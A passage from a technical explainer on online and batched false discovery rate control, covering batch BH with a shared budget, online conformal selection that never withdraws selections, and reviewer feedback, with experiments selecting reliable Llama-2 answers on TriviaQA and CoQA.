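The FDR proof requires the p-values of true claims to be independent of one another and of those of false claims. P-values for several claims from one response break this condition, as do conformal p-values that share a calibration set. Without independence, if each true claim's p-value is still valid given the earlier decisions, Ramdas and colleagues prove a weaker result, which limits the ratio of expected false accusations to expected flags. *e-GAI* (2025) develops versions of both procedures that use e-values.

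### Daily batches with a shared budget

A deployer that can wait until the end of the day doesn't have to decide one claim at a time. Zrnic and colleagues run BH on each batch but vary its level so that

sum over batches of: level × R⁺ / (R⁺ + flags in all other batches) ≤ α

Here R⁺ is the largest number of flags the batch could have had if one of its p-values had been 0. It is usually one more than the actual number.

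Suppose BH runs at 5% on the first day and makes nine flags, so that R⁺ is 10. On the second day it runs at 4% and flags nothing, so R⁺ is 1. The first day contributes 5% to the sum, and the second contributes 4% × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.4%, because a single false accusation that day would have been one of ten flags across both days. If neither day had produced a flag, each would have contributed its full level. The levels must therefore fall during a long run of days without flags, whereas daily BH at a fixed level makes no such adjustment.

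The method is ordinary BH when there is a single batch, and almost the same as LORD when each batch contains one claim. The proof again requires that p-values for true claims are independent, and that lowering any p-value never reduces the total number of flags in later batches. Zrnic and colleagues also provide a version for p-values that are positively dependent within a day and independent between days.

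### Flags that are never withdrawn

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*, take a position between LORD and rerunning BH. Their method never withdraws a selection, but it can go back and select an earlier item once more evidence has arrived. (In the title, "accept" and "reject" refer to the null hypothesis, so rejecting means selecting an item.)

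Each item j has a weight γⱼ fixed in advance, and the weights sum to at most 1. After each arrival, the method finds the largest k for which at least k items so far have p-values at or below kαγⱼ, and it selects those items. New arrivals can only raise k, so the method never drops an earlier selection. If the deployer knows that m items will arrive and gives each a weight of 1/m, the method is BH with the missing p-values treated as 1.

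Liu and colleagues tested it on two question-answering benchmarks, TriviaQA and CoQA, with answers from Llama-2-13B-chat. They used 400 questions to train a predictor of answer quality, 400 for calibration and 200 as the incoming stream. They varied the target from 0 to 80% and measured the results after 50, 100, 150 and 200 questions. Averaged over 100 runs, the share of bad answers among those selected stayed below the target at all four points.

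The result concerns wrongly accepted claims, as do the experiments by Gui, Jin and Ren that this experiment builds on. If the labels were swapped to limit false accusations, the method might flag a claim weeks after clearing it, with no new evidence about that claim, and the person accused would find that hard to accept.

The streams were also short. Liu and colleagues' main simulations used weights that shrink by 1% with each item, which makes the thousandth item's threshold about 23,000 times stricter than the first item's for the same k. A permanent service would need weights that shrink far more slowly. The guarantee also requires the stream to stay exchangeable with the calibration data, and Liu and colleagues say it doesn't hold if the data shift over time.

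Their method gets no feedback on whether its selections were right, but a deployer with reviewers does. Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, show how to use such feedback within a fixed batch. Their procedure sets items aside one by one, starting with the least promising. Reviewers can label these items, and the procedure can use the labels to rerank the rest. It stops when the estimated share of errors among the remaining items falls to the target, and the FDR guarantee still holds.
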